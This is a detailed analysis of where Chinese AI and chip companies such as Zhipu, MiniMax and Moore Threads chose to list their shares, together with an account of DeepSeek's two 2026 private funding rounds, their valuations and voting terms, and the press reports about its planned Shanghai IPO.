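Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a memory chip maker based in Wuhan, is not in the table because its progress towards a listing is unconfirmed. AsiaOne illustrated its June article on mainland IPOs with YMTC's logo, but the article gave no filing, fundraising target or date for the company.

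YMTC's listing status is easier to check than that of a company planning to list in Hong Kong, because the CSRC's Hubei office would have a record of any pre-listing tutoring.

### Second listings planned by Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax were already trading in Hong Kong when they began preparing to sell shares on the mainland. In June, Zhipu said it aimed to raise 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market, AsiaOne reported. This is about four times what it raised in its Hong Kong IPO.

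In July, however, Zhipu sold new Hong Kong shares worth about 27 billion yuan, well above the amount it aimed to raise in Shanghai. The sale may have made the Shanghai listing less urgent, but Zhipu may not have abandoned the plan, since listing there would also give it access to mainland investors.

A second listing should be fairly simple for Zhipu because it is a mainland company with H shares in Hong Kong, so the same company can issue A shares in Shanghai. MiniMax would have to list its Cayman company on the mainland or reorganise the group first. MiniMax's tutoring record should show which company is preparing to list.

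MiniMax began tutoring only at the end of May, so it could hardly have applied much before the reference date. If it chooses the STAR Market, revenue is unlikely to be an obstacle, because its 2025 revenue of $79 million was more than 500 million yuan and the fourth listing standard requires 300 million. It may therefore not need the special route Shanghai opened in June for AI developers with little revenue.

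## Choosing between Hong Kong and the mainland

By August 2026 a loss-making Chinese AI company could list in Hong Kong or Shanghai. Eight companies new to the stock market were already trading, four in each city. The choice affects who can buy the shares, which currency the company receives and how easily it can raise more money later. A company that lists in one market can still add the other.

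### What speaks for each exchange

Hong Kong gives a company access to international investors, and the mainland exchanges give it access to domestic ones, particularly individuals, Gordon explained. But the two groups overlap. Citi banker Simon Yuan said that roughly half the demand for Chinese companies listing in Hong Kong came from China and half from abroad, The Express Tribune reported. Shanghai has the advantage for a company that wants long-term domestic shareholders, such as the social security fund and industrial funds mentioned by bankers in 上海证券报's *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速*. Unitree used its IPO to bring in shareholders that might also buy its robots.

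A Hong Kong listing raises Hong Kong dollars, which a company can freely convert and spend abroad. A Shanghai listing raises yuan, and China restricts large transfers out of the country. That restriction matters little to a company that spends mostly in China. Zhipu wants to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai and spend 12 billion of it on its general-purpose AI models, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). It used its Hong Kong listing to raise dollars, getting about $3 billion in September from bonds that investors can convert into its Hong Kong shares, as 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reported.

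Having an offshore parent and foreign shareholders is another reason to list in Hong Kong, though a weaker reason since the CSRC began telling some red-chip companies to unwind their offshore structures. Foreign funds can sell their Hong Kong shares for a currency they can move abroad. Shanghai may still be possible for a company with an offshore parent. *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (东方财富网, 2026) describes an October tutoring report that names MiniMax Group Inc., the Cayman company that trades in Hong Kong. MiniMax therefore appears to want to list that company in Shanghai without moving it to the mainland first.

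When a mainland company lists in Hong Kong, some of its existing shareholders' shares can remain unlisted. At the end of November, 224.5 million of Zhipu's 487.6 million shares, or 46%, were still unlisted, according to its monthly return, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). A Shanghai listing would normally let holders of the unlisted shares sell them there after a lock-up.

Neither Shanghai nor Hong Kong is reliably faster to join. Unitree started trading in Shanghai five months after the exchange accepted its application, but part of its review had taken place in private before that. In Hong Kong, Kunlunxin was still waiting almost six months after it filed. The Hong Kong queue has grown since June, when it held just over 500 applications. The accounting firm EY counted about 610 on 20 November, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong IPO proceeds set to hit 5-year high in 2026* (2026).

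Once a company has listed, it can clearly raise more money faster in Hong Kong. Shareholders can give it a general mandate, which is standing permission to issue a limited number of new shares, and it can then sell them to professional investors within days. On the mainland, a listed company normally has to go through another exchange review and CSRC registration. Zhipu used its mandate in September to sell HK$15.7 billion of shares, ten weeks after agreeing a HK$31.4 billion sale. Including the bonds, it raised about HK$71 billion in that time, roughly 16 times its IPO proceeds. Iluvatar CoreX was also seeking HK$7.1 billion in July, according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026). Raising money quickly doesn't guarantee a good price, though, and Zhipu sold its September shares at HK$714 each, 55% below the July price.

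Losses no longer decide where a company lists, because both exchanges have routes for unprofitable companies. Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million and was still preparing to list in Shanghai. Investors may be stricter than the exchanges. Simon Yuan expected model developers that list in Hong Kong in 2027 to need a proven business model and strong growth and profitability, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *花旗：中国AI供应链企业赴港上市势头料将稳健* (2026).

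A company that lists in Shanghai receives only the offer price for its shares, not the high market prices the exchange is known for. Moore Threads, MetaX, CXMT and Unitree sold their shares for between 13% and 19% of the first-day closing price. In Hong Kong, Biren got 57% and MiniMax 48%. Zhipu got about 88%, because its shares rose only about 13% on their first day, according to 钛媒体's *大模型“双雄”回A记* (2026). The founders and early investors of a Shanghai company may still benefit from the higher market price when their lock-ups end.

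Hong Kong is better for a company that wants to keep its plans private, because it accepts confidential applications, whereas Shanghai's pre-listing tutoring records are public. After listing, companies on mainland exchanges must report results every quarter, while Hong Kong requires only half-year and annual results.

Officials favour mainland listings for strategic technology companies. In June, regulators promised to support listings by start-ups in fields such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion, AsiaOne reported. Shanghai opened its special route for AI developers the same month. A chip or AI company that chooses Hong Kong still faces the CSRC's national security test.

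### Fortune's national champion pattern

Gordon suggested that "national champions" list on the mainland, at least at first, while large internet companies prefer Hong Kong. He used the term for companies that dominate their category or are working to replace foreign technology restricted by American export controls. His mainland examples were Unitree, Moore Threads, CXMT and DeepSeek, which reportedly planned to list there. His Hong Kong examples were Baidu, Shein and the social media company Xiaohongshu.

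The AI chip designers are the best comparison, because they do similar work and listed at almost the same time. Moore Threads and MetaX chose Shanghai, while Biren and Iluvatar CoreX chose Hong Kong. If replacing Nvidia's chips makes a company a national champion, Moore Threads and Biren both qualify, so that status doesn't explain why they chose different exchanges.

Zhipu is another exception. It is a mainland company and ranked first by 2024 revenue among China's independent developers of general-purpose models, according to research cited by 财经网, but its first listing was in Hong Kong. If all eight newly listed companies count as national champions, the pattern holds for four of them, which is no better than chance. MiniMax may not belong in the group because it sells mainly to consumers and mostly abroad. Without it, the pattern holds for four of seven.

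Gordon's claim about internet companies fits his examples better, but the companies' corporate structure may explain their choice of exchange equally well. Baidu's parent, for instance, is a Cayman company, which makes Hong Kong the easier place to list whatever its business.

Timing probably mattered too. Technology companies raised $15.7 billion from mainland listings in 2023 but only $2.7 billion in 2024, according to LSEG figures reported by AsiaOne, and some companies rushed to Hong Kong instead. A company planning its IPO in 2025 had good reason to doubt that it could list in Shanghai. The written listing rules were less of an obstacle. Zhipu's reported growth implies 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan, just above the 300 million that Shanghai's fourth listing standard requires.

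The pattern better predicts where strategic companies eventually want to list than where they list first. Zhipu and Kunlunxin both planned mainland listings after applying in Hong Kong. A company's legal structure and existing investors are better clues to its first exchange than its importance to the state.

### How much money each market raised

Listings in Hong Kong raised far more than those on the mainland in the first half of 2026, but the published totals cover different periods and kinds of company. *AI-related IPOs raise nearly 100B HKD in Hong Kong in 6 months* (闫, 2026) reports the figure for AI-related IPOs given by the city's financial secretary, Paul Chan. The nine-month total comes from 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, and HKEX's eleven-month total comes from 钛媒体's *港交所：11月底证券市场市价总值为41.5万亿港元* (2026). Xinhua reported EY's technology figure, and AsiaOne reported LSEG's.

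| Market | Period | Raised | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly HK$100 billion ($12.75 billion) | IPOs that Chan classed as AI-related |
| Hong Kong | January to September 2026 | HK$388 billion (about $49 billion) | 118 listings in all industries |
| Hong Kong | January to November 2026 | HK$410.3 billion (about $52 billion) | 130 listings in all industries |
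| Hong Kong | EY's 2026 reporting period | HK$213.4 billion (about $27 billion) | 55 technology IPOs |
| Mainland | 1 January to 18 June 2026 | $3.1 billion | Technology IPOs, before CXMT |

Chan's AI-related IPOs made up about 55% of the money raised in Hong Kong IPOs in those six months. The category must be broad, because Biren, Zhipu and MiniMax together raised less than HK$15 billion. Most of the HK$100 billion went to other companies, probably including many hardware suppliers. Comparing this figure with the mainland's $3.1 billion therefore doesn't show that Hong Kong is four times as important for AI companies.

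The mainland figure was also out of date within six weeks. CXMT and Unitree alone added about $9.5 billion, which brought the mainland total for technology companies to at least $12.6 billion by the end of August. That was more than three times the $3.6 billion raised there in all of 2025, though less than in 2023. In 2025 Chinese technology companies raised $6.6 billion in Hong Kong, nearly twice as much as on the mainland.

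Totals for the same year can also differ. Ng put Hong Kong's 2025 IPO proceeds at HK$280 billion ($35.7 billion), while HKEX's chief executive gave $39.5 billion, according to Liu (2026), in *HK IPO fundraising reaches $41b, as another record expected in 2026*. A 10% difference between two sources may therefore reflect only how they count. The quarterly record in Business Standard's *AI deal frenzy powers Hong Kong fundraising to a record in Jul-Sep* (2026) covers much more than IPOs. It also counts placements of new shares and sales of large blocks of existing shares, so it would include Zhipu's July and September share sales, which an IPO total leaves out.

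Fundraising in Hong Kong also appears to have slowed sharply in the autumn. If the nine-month and eleven-month totals use the same definition, companies raised only about HK$22 billion in October and November, compared with about HK$72 billion in the same months of 2025, based on the published growth rates. A company choosing an exchange in December faced a much weaker market than the 57% rise over the first eleven months suggests.

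### Listing in both places

Luxshare and Zhongji Innolight listed in Shenzhen years before they came to Hong Kong. A Hong Kong listing gives a company with A shares more international investors and money to spend abroad.

Zhipu and MiniMax took the opposite order, starting in Hong Kong, where they raised money early. The CSRC later made the mainland more welcoming by promising to support such listings. Ho-Yin Lee, a Citigroup banker, told Reuters that a mainland listing would give Hong Kong-listed companies "a deep pool of capital" and "great domestic branding", though bankers earn fees from listings and so have a reason to recommend a second one.

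A company may also need a different pitch for each market. According to 钛媒体, Hong Kong investors look for global growth, while STAR Market investors look for advanced technology that replaces foreign products. The outlet expected Zhipu to stress its work with Chinese-made chips when pitching to Shanghai investors.

Existing shareholders did not welcome the plans at first. MiniMax announced on 31 May that it was considering a Shanghai listing, and its shares fell 15.7% the next day and another 5.7% the day after, according to 雷达财经's *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026). Zhipu's shares dropped from a peak of HK$1,993 on 29 May to HK$1,300 a week later. Investors could buy shares in few other AI model developers, and more listings would make the two companies' shares less scarce. Issuing new shares would also dilute existing shareholders' stakes. Zhipu's shares had risen back to HK$1,660 by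 17 June.

Neither company is known to have completed its second listing by early December. Zhipu reached the final inspection of its tutoring on 17 June, but its monthly return for November shows no A shares. MiniMax was still in tutoring in mid-October. It had warned in May that its plan might change or never go ahead.

### How Stock Connect narrows the difference

Stock Connect lets mainland investors buy eligible Hong Kong shares through the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, and lets Hong Kong and international investors buy eligible mainland shares. A company listed in one market can therefore attract buyers from the other without a second listing. In June, five months after Zhipu's IPO, the Shanghai exchange added the company to the Hong Kong shares that mainland investors could buy, according to a headline in National Business Daily (2026).

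The link covers trading in existing shares, not IPOs. It can raise demand and make the shares easier to sell, but the company gets no money from the trades. The two markets and their prices remain separate because an investor cannot turn an A share into an H share.

Access to mainland investors through Stock Connect can be valuable even to a company that doesn't need cash, such as Baidu. It listed on Nasdaq in 2005 and added a secondary listing in Hong Kong in 2021. Only companies with a primary listing in Hong Kong qualify for Stock Connect, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu’s Shares Slide in Hong Kong on Dual-Primary Listing Debut* (2026), so mainland investors couldn't buy Baidu's shares through it. On 22 July Baidu (2026) announced that it had applied to make its Hong Kong listing a primary one, alongside its primary listing on Nasdaq, and expected the change to take effect within the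 year.

Baidu's Hong Kong listing changed from secondary to dual-primary on 1 September, and HKEX removed the "S" that marks a secondary listing from its share name. The Shanghai exchange announced on 4 September that it would admit Baidu's shares to Stock Connect, and the Shenzhen exchange followed on 7 September, according to 金融界's *百度A类普通股获纳入深港通标的证券 自9月7日起生效* (2026). Both decisions took effect on 7 September, allowing mainland investors to trade the Hong Kong shares in yuan, a benefit that Global Times' *Baidu dual-primary listing draws attention, expected to expand investor base* (2026) had described a week earlier.

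Morgan Stanley forecast that mainland investors would buy a net $3 billion to $6.8 billion of Baidu's Hong Kong shares within six to twelve months of its joining Stock Connect. 证券时报's *百度获纳入“沪港通”， 南向资金量或达470亿港元* reported another forecast, of about $6 billion in two to four months. Both forecasts are for trading in Baidu's shares, so Baidu would not receive the money. Baidu told the newspaper that it would not issue shares or bonds to raise funds, and that it held more than $40 billion in cash and investments.

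Baidu's share price showed no sign of a lasting rise in the first days. The shares fell 2.6% when its status changed, and more than 4.5% on the first day of mainland trading, according to 香港商報's *獲納入港股通首日 百度收盤跌逾4.5%* (2026). Hong Kong's main index fell 0.93% that day. Traders had known about the plan since July and may have bought early to sell to the new investors. Baidu had also just reported a 68% fall in quarterly profit. Two days of prices are too few to test a forecast for the next year, but they show that joining the link does not guarantee an immediate gain.

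### A worked choice

Suppose a model developer had revenue of 400 million yuan last year and lost 1.5 billion. It needs to raise 3 billion yuan and starts preparing in January 2027. Its revenue is high enough to qualify as a Commercial Company under Hong Kong's Chapter 18C and to meet Shanghai's fourth standard, and it meets both exchanges' other tests.

**With an offshore parent and foreign investors.** The developer has a Cayman parent, foreign funds own 60% of it, and it rents half of its computing power abroad. Moving the shareholders to a mainland company would take six to twelve months, ending between July 2027 and January 2028. If Hong Kong then took six months, the company would list between January and July 2028. Shanghai would require at least three months of tutoring and, at Unitree's pace, another five months from acceptance to trading, so the company would list there between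 March and September 2028.

Hong Kong is the better choice here, although it saves only about two months. The foreign funds have to agree to the restructuring, and they are more likely to if they can later sell their shares for money they can take abroad. The company also needs foreign currency for its computing costs. Trying to keep the Cayman parent, as Momenta did, could save up to a year, but the company would lose time if the CSRC told it to unwind that structure halfway through the application. MiniMax's plan to list a Cayman company in Shanghai is not yet a reliable model, because MiniMax hasn't completed it.

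If the same developer were instead a mainland joint-stock company owned by Chinese funds, with its customers and computing in China, it could start pre-listing tutoring immediately and list in Shanghai in about eight months, or in Hong Kong in about six. It could pay its costs in yuan, and a mainland listing could bring in state-backed investors and industrial customers as shareholders.

The main argument against Shanghai is the low offer price. Suppose a company wants to raise 3 billion yuan and would be worth 60 billion yuan at the end of its first day in either market. If it sold shares in Hong Kong at half that value, it would have to sell 10% of the company. If it sold them in Shanghai at 18% of that value, as CXMT and Unitree did, it would have to sell 28%. To sell only 10% in Shanghai, it would need a first-day value about 2.8 times as high, or 167 billion yuan.

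Companies are probably valued more highly on their first day of trading in Shanghai, but nobody can know by how much before the share sale. A developer should choose Shanghai if domestic shareholders and official support would bring it business. If its owners care more about keeping their stake, or expect to need more money within a year, they should list in Hong Kong first and apply in Shanghai later, as Zhipu has done.

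## Why DeepSeek took outside money, and on what terms

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. It then raised about 156 billion yuan in two private rounds, more than twice what CXMT raised in its IPO. Almost none of the new investors can vote on company decisions.

### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, uses computer models to trade. Liang said in a interview with 暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), that many of the fund's original staff had worked on AI. He set up DeepSeek as a separate company because language models had little to do with trading. High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek until 2026, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026).

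Liang talked to venture capital funds in 2023 and found them reluctant to pay for research. Such funds have to sell their stakes within a few years, so they want products and revenue early. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that he had no plans to raise money and that the obstacle was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not a lack of cash.

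In February 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was considering outside funding to pay for chips and servers, and that two state investors, China Investment Corporation and the National Social Security Fund, had approached it. A DeepSeek insider dismissed the report as a "rumor", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Source Denies Chinese AI Startup Is Mulling Outside Funding, Report Says*. No funding round followed for more than a year, so the report was either wrong or very early.

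### The first round, April to June 2026

In April 2026 DeepSeek began talks to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion or more, according to five people cited by The Information and summarised by the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. On those terms, it would have sold about 3% of the company. The round that closed in June raised about 51 billion yuan, often rounded to 50 billion ($7.4 billion). DeepSeek raised roughly 25 times the minimum amount reported in April, at about five times the minimum valuation.

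Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself. The press had expected a state semiconductor fund known as the Big Fund to lead the round, but Liang became the largest investor, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The largest outside investors were Tencent, with 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL, with 5 billion.

DeepSeek did not confirm the reported amounts, but the company register supports them. Most outside investors put their money into a partnership, and the register shows their shares of it. Tencent holds just over 33%, CATL and a related fund about 17%, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital about 10% each, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Those shares match the reported amounts if the partnership took in about 30 billion yuan.

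The register also helps to settle DeepSeek's valuation, on which press reports differed. The partnership received 8.52% of DeepSeek for its 30 billion yuan, which values the whole company at about 352 billion yuan. This agrees with the $52 billion post-money valuation that the Financial Times reported, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's DeepSeek considers new fundraising after first round* (2026). Other figures were higher. Jiang's source put the post-money valuation at about 400 billion yuan, and the newsletter Sinocism gave a pre-money valuation of 367.5 billion, which implies about 418 billion post-money.

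### What the investors accepted

Commercial investors accepted a five-year lock-up and received no voting rights, Gordon wrote, citing The Information. They also got no board seats, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026). The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that invested 1 billion yuan, received voting rights and had no lock-up.

The register confirms the voting part of this arrangement. The state fund holds its 0.28% of DeepSeek directly. The commercial investors are limited partners in the partnership, so they share in its profits while a general partner manages it and votes its DeepSeek shares. Liang owns 99% of the general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*.

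Liang therefore controlled about 99.7% of the votes after the first round. The state fund's 0.28% is too small to block a decision. Any influence the fund has comes from its connection to the government or from unpublished contract terms.

The lock-up is known only from press reports and does not appear in the register. The reports do not give a starting date, but if the five years run from the investment, they end in mid-2031. In that case, if DeepSeek listed in 2027, the commercial investors would have to wait about four more years to sell. Even then, the partnership would own the shares, so Liang's company would have to sell them on the investors' behalf.

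The state fund could sell earlier, but mainland law bars anyone who held shares before an IPO from selling them for at least a year after the listing, and recent investors may have to wait longer.

### The second round, July to October 2026

DeepSeek started talks about a second round in July, about a month after closing the first. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reported that the company wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan ($71 billion). Gordon described $71 billion as the highest valuation DeepSeek might seek, but the valuation later rose above that.

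On 25 July Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round after Liang's remarks to investors leaked online. By 5 August DeepSeek had reopened talks and wanted 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). As of 31 August 2026, DeepSeek had completed the first round and was still negotiating the second.

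In early September, Zhitong Finance said the round was nearly finished and the 500 billion yuan valuation was pre-money. On 22 October the Shanghai Securities News reported a new target of about 100 billion yuan, double the earlier amount, and expected the round to close within days, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that DeepSeek had already completed the round at $15 billion, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

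The new investors appeared in the register in November. They had invested through a second partnership, which Liang also controls through Hangzhou Chengce. The table shows how much the main investors put into each round, in billions of yuan, with a dash where no investment is known. Most first-round amounts come from press reports. The second-round amounts are estimates based on each investor's share of the partnership and Tencent's reported contribution of 10 billion yuan.

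| Investor | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | — |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL | 5 | 10 |
| IDG Capital, a venture capital firm | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase, a games company | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com, an online retailer | 3 | — |
| Monolith, a venture capital firm | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | — |
| China Mobile | — | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | — | 8 |
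| Others | 3 | 56 |

The second partnership has 31 outside investors, including the phone maker Vivo, the appliance maker Midea and the social media company Xiaohongshu. Many more companies invested indirectly. Thirteen listed companies, including the chip designer MetaX and the bubble tea chain Mixue, put money into Monolith's fund, according to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026).

Yang's sources said DeepSeek set nearly all the terms of the round. Investors from the first round had priority. DeepSeek vetted the companies behind each fund and turned down one company that several funds wanted to bring in. Some investors asked for better terms, but DeepSeek would not negotiate and gave them little information about itself.

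The reports on the November filing do not mention a lock-up, so the five-year term is known only for the first round. The voting arrangement in the filing is much the same as in the first round.

Liang's economic stake has fallen, but the estimates of it are not fully consistent. 虎嗅 put it at 84.29% after the first round, while 钛媒体 cited a Bloomberg estimate of about 78%. After the second round it was about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The second round should have reduced 84.29% to about 70%, or 78% to about 64%. The differences probably come from how each source counted the shares he holds through other companies.

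### Reconciling the valuations

The table uses exchange rates of about 6.76 yuan to the dollar for the first three rows and 6.71 for the last. The first round's valuations are calculated from the register, and the other post-money figures are sums of the reported amounts.

| Stage | Pre-money | New money | Post-money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, closed in June | 301 billion yuan ($45 billion) | 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | 352 billion yuan ($52 billion) |
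| Second round, July proposal | 480 billion yuan ($71 billion) | At least 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) | At least 490 billion yuan ($72 billion) |
| Second round, August and September proposal | 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) | 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 550 billion yuan ($81 billion) |
| Second round, completed in October | 500 billion yuan ($75 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) | 605.5 billion yuan ($90 billion) |

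The price of a DeepSeek share rose 42% between the rounds, measured from the first round's post-money valuation of 352 billion yuan to the second's pre-money valuation of 500 billion. The post-money valuation rose 72%, but much of that increase is the new investors' cash.

Reports put the final amount at $15 billion or, in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, nearly $16 billion. The lower figure matches the target of 100 billion yuan, and the higher one matches the total of 105.5 billion yuan in later Chinese reports.

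Those reports also gave a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, which appears to be 10 billion too high. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, so the new shares make up 17.4% of the company. If investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for them, the whole company was worth about 605 billion, which matches a pre-money valuation of 500 billion plus the new money.

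The second partnership holds slightly less, 17.3%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Judging by their shares in the partnership, its investors put in about 104.5 billion yuan. The remaining 1 billion must have come from an existing shareholder, because the partnership was the only new shareholder. It may have come from the state AI fund, which invested the same amount directly in the first round, but no report confirms this.

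### Keeping researchers

Gordon cited reports that DeepSeek raised money to keep its staff, because rivals with high valuations were offering its researchers stock options. Options on a private company's shares are hard to value until an outsider has bought some of the shares. Selling a small stake would have given DeepSeek's shares a price. The plan reported in April fits this purpose well, since High-Flyer could probably have supplied the $300 million itself.

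There is good evidence that rivals were recruiting DeepSeek's researchers. In September, three months after the first round closed, Zhitong Finance reported that researchers had left for ByteDance and Xiaomi, so a high valuation had not solved the problem. DeepSeek's listing plans may help more, since employees can eventually sell listed shares to anyone.

Liang sounded less worried. In a leaked transcript of his meeting with investors, which Momentum Asia published in English, he said that training people would end the shortage of AI talent within two or three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Liang was also talking about the whole industry, and a few departures in the meantime can badly hurt a company with about 300 employees.

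Staff costs cannot explain the size of the two rounds. DeepSeek announced in September that it would hire 150 more people, but 156 billion yuan would come to nearly 350 million yuan for each of 450 employees.

### Computing costs

Computing needs explain the size much better. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*, attributed Liang's change of mind to rising computing costs. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash*, DeepSeek wanted the second round to pay for its own data centres and AI chips. Global Times reported that the company is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. An analyst cited in the same article believed the model DeepSeek was training already had more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The analyst expected most leading Chinese models to have between 5 and 8 trillion in 2027.

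DeepSeek is also developing its own AI chip, according to Reuters. 钛媒体 estimated that designing an advanced chip costs between 3.5 billion and 7 billion yuan, and that DeepSeek's total chip spending could exceed 10 billion yuan once production and data centres are included. This may explain why Liang's view of money changed. In 2024 he couldn't buy the American chips he wanted at any price, but money can help DeepSeek design its own chip and build data centres around Chinese hardware.

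Gordon argued that DeepSeek didn't really need outside funding because High-Flyer could pay for years of research. That was reasonable for DeepSeek's earlier budgets, but the two rounds raised nearly three times High-Flyer's last known valuation, which ChinaTalk put at $8 billion (about 54 billion yuan).

The amount raised isn't a reliable guide to what DeepSeek plans to spend. DeepSeek doubled its target in the second round because investors wanted more shares, according to Yicai Global. It may have taken some of the money as a reserve because the terms were so favourable.

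### State interest

State investors had wanted to buy into DeepSeek since at least early 2025. They supplied 27% of the second round, or about 28 billion yuan, according to the media reports 刘 cited. The government was also taking more interest in who owned Chinese AI companies. In April 2026 China's main economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its permission, Fortune (2026) reported. DeepSeek had reason to expect the same treatment.

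钛媒体 suggested that DeepSeek held the second round to bring in more state funds before its planned IPO. The larger state share fits this theory, but the article gave no direct evidence of the motive.

The terms suggest that the state had limited power over the deal. Its AI fund supplied only 2% of the first round. In the second, one state investor refused to put money into a partnership that Liang controlled, according to 杨, and DeepSeek went ahead without it. State interest can explain why one fund received votes and an earlier exit, but it explains less well why DeepSeek raised money at all, since Liang had gone without state investors for more than a year after they first approached him.

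## Reports that DeepSeek would list in Shanghai

Almost everything known about DeepSeek's listing plans comes from journalists' unnamed sources. As of 6 December 2026, no news report had described a tutoring record for DeepSeek or quoted a company statement about a listing. The table lists the reports that added new information, each under the outlet that published it first.

| Date | Outlet | Sources | What it reported | What it left open |
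|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Bloomberg | People familiar with the matter | Preparing a mainland IPO; application in late 2026 or early 2027; listing in 2027 | The bank; the dates could change |
| 14 July | The Information | Three people with knowledge of the matter | Possible Shanghai offering in 2027 | A firm date |
| 23 July | Fortune | None named | STAR Market listing in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest | Where the date came from |
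| 9 September | Reuters | Two people familiar with the matter | CITIC Securities hired; process to begin in 2026 | Date, amount and valuation |
| 15 September | Reuters | Two people with knowledge of the matter | Plan to hire Yan Wentao as first chief financial officer | When Yan would start |
| 22 October | The Wall Street Journal | People familiar with the matter | Faster preparations for a possible listing early in 2027 | Whether the listing would go ahead |

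### What was known on 31 August

In mid-July, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had begun preparing to list on the mainland and was talking to accountants and banks, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026). 钛媒体 wrote that the company wanted to finish its financial reports by the end of December and apply in late 2026 or early 2027. Harici wrote in *China’s DeepSeek prepares for 2027 mainland IPO* that the application date depended on when the reports were ready. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to 投资界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026).

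The Information published its own account within about a day, naming Shanghai as the likely place for a listing (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026, *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans*). Two newsrooms reported the plan from their own sources, which is fairly good evidence that it exists, although the same people may have spoken to both.

Most other July coverage added no evidence. Ведомости's *Bloomberg* (2026) repeated the Bloomberg story in Russian on 14 July. On 22 July, 毛 (2026), in *上市前夜DeepSeek好忙，梁文锋登顶AI创始人财富榜*, presented the same schedule as fact without naming a source, which made the plan seem much firmer than it was.

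On 23 July Gordon gave the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest listing date. Bloomberg gave only the year, 2027, which deserves more trust because Gordon did not explain where the quarter came from. Fan and Li, who write for Bloomberg, mentioned the listing plan again on 25 July, but they were restating their own outlet's story.

As of 31 August, reports that DeepSeek would list relied on unnamed sources, which made them slightly stronger evidence than speculation. The company was reportedly talking to banks, but no outlet had reported that it had chosen one.

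### CITIC Securities

Reuters reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, which also sponsored Unitree's IPO, to prepare a STAR Market listing. Neither company immediately responded to questions, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026).

Two Chinese outlets, citing their own sources, described a less advanced arrangement the same day. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) reported that a source had told 21st Century Business Herald that the earlier report was true, but that CITIC was still doing due diligence and had not signed a tutoring agreement. 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had discussed tutoring with several leading brokers, including CITIC, and its headline called CITIC only a possible choice. "Hired" probably meant that DeepSeek had picked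 CITIC and let it start work.

腾讯科技 is the technology news outlet of Tencent, DeepSeek's largest outside investor. The outlet's reporters may have unusually good access, but Tencent also gains if people expect a listing.

The story changed as other outlets repeated it. Reuters reported that two sources expected DeepSeek to begin the IPO process in 2026, which it could do by registering for tutoring. 腾讯科技 reported that the same two sources expected DeepSeek to submit its application in 2026. This is a much stronger claim, because tutoring comes before the application and normally takes at least three months.

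The company register later showed another link between the two companies. IT之家 reported that CITIC's investment arm supplied 7.65% of the capital in the partnership through which outsiders joined DeepSeek's second funding round. That works out at about 1.3% of DeepSeek. The investment makes the report that CITIC is running the IPO more plausible, but doesn't prove it. It also gives CITIC another reason to want a listing.

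This report moved DeepSeek's plan up to the "bank hired" step of the ladder. The evidence that DeepSeek had hired a bank still comes only from unnamed sources, though at least three newsrooms had such sources.

### The first chief financial officer

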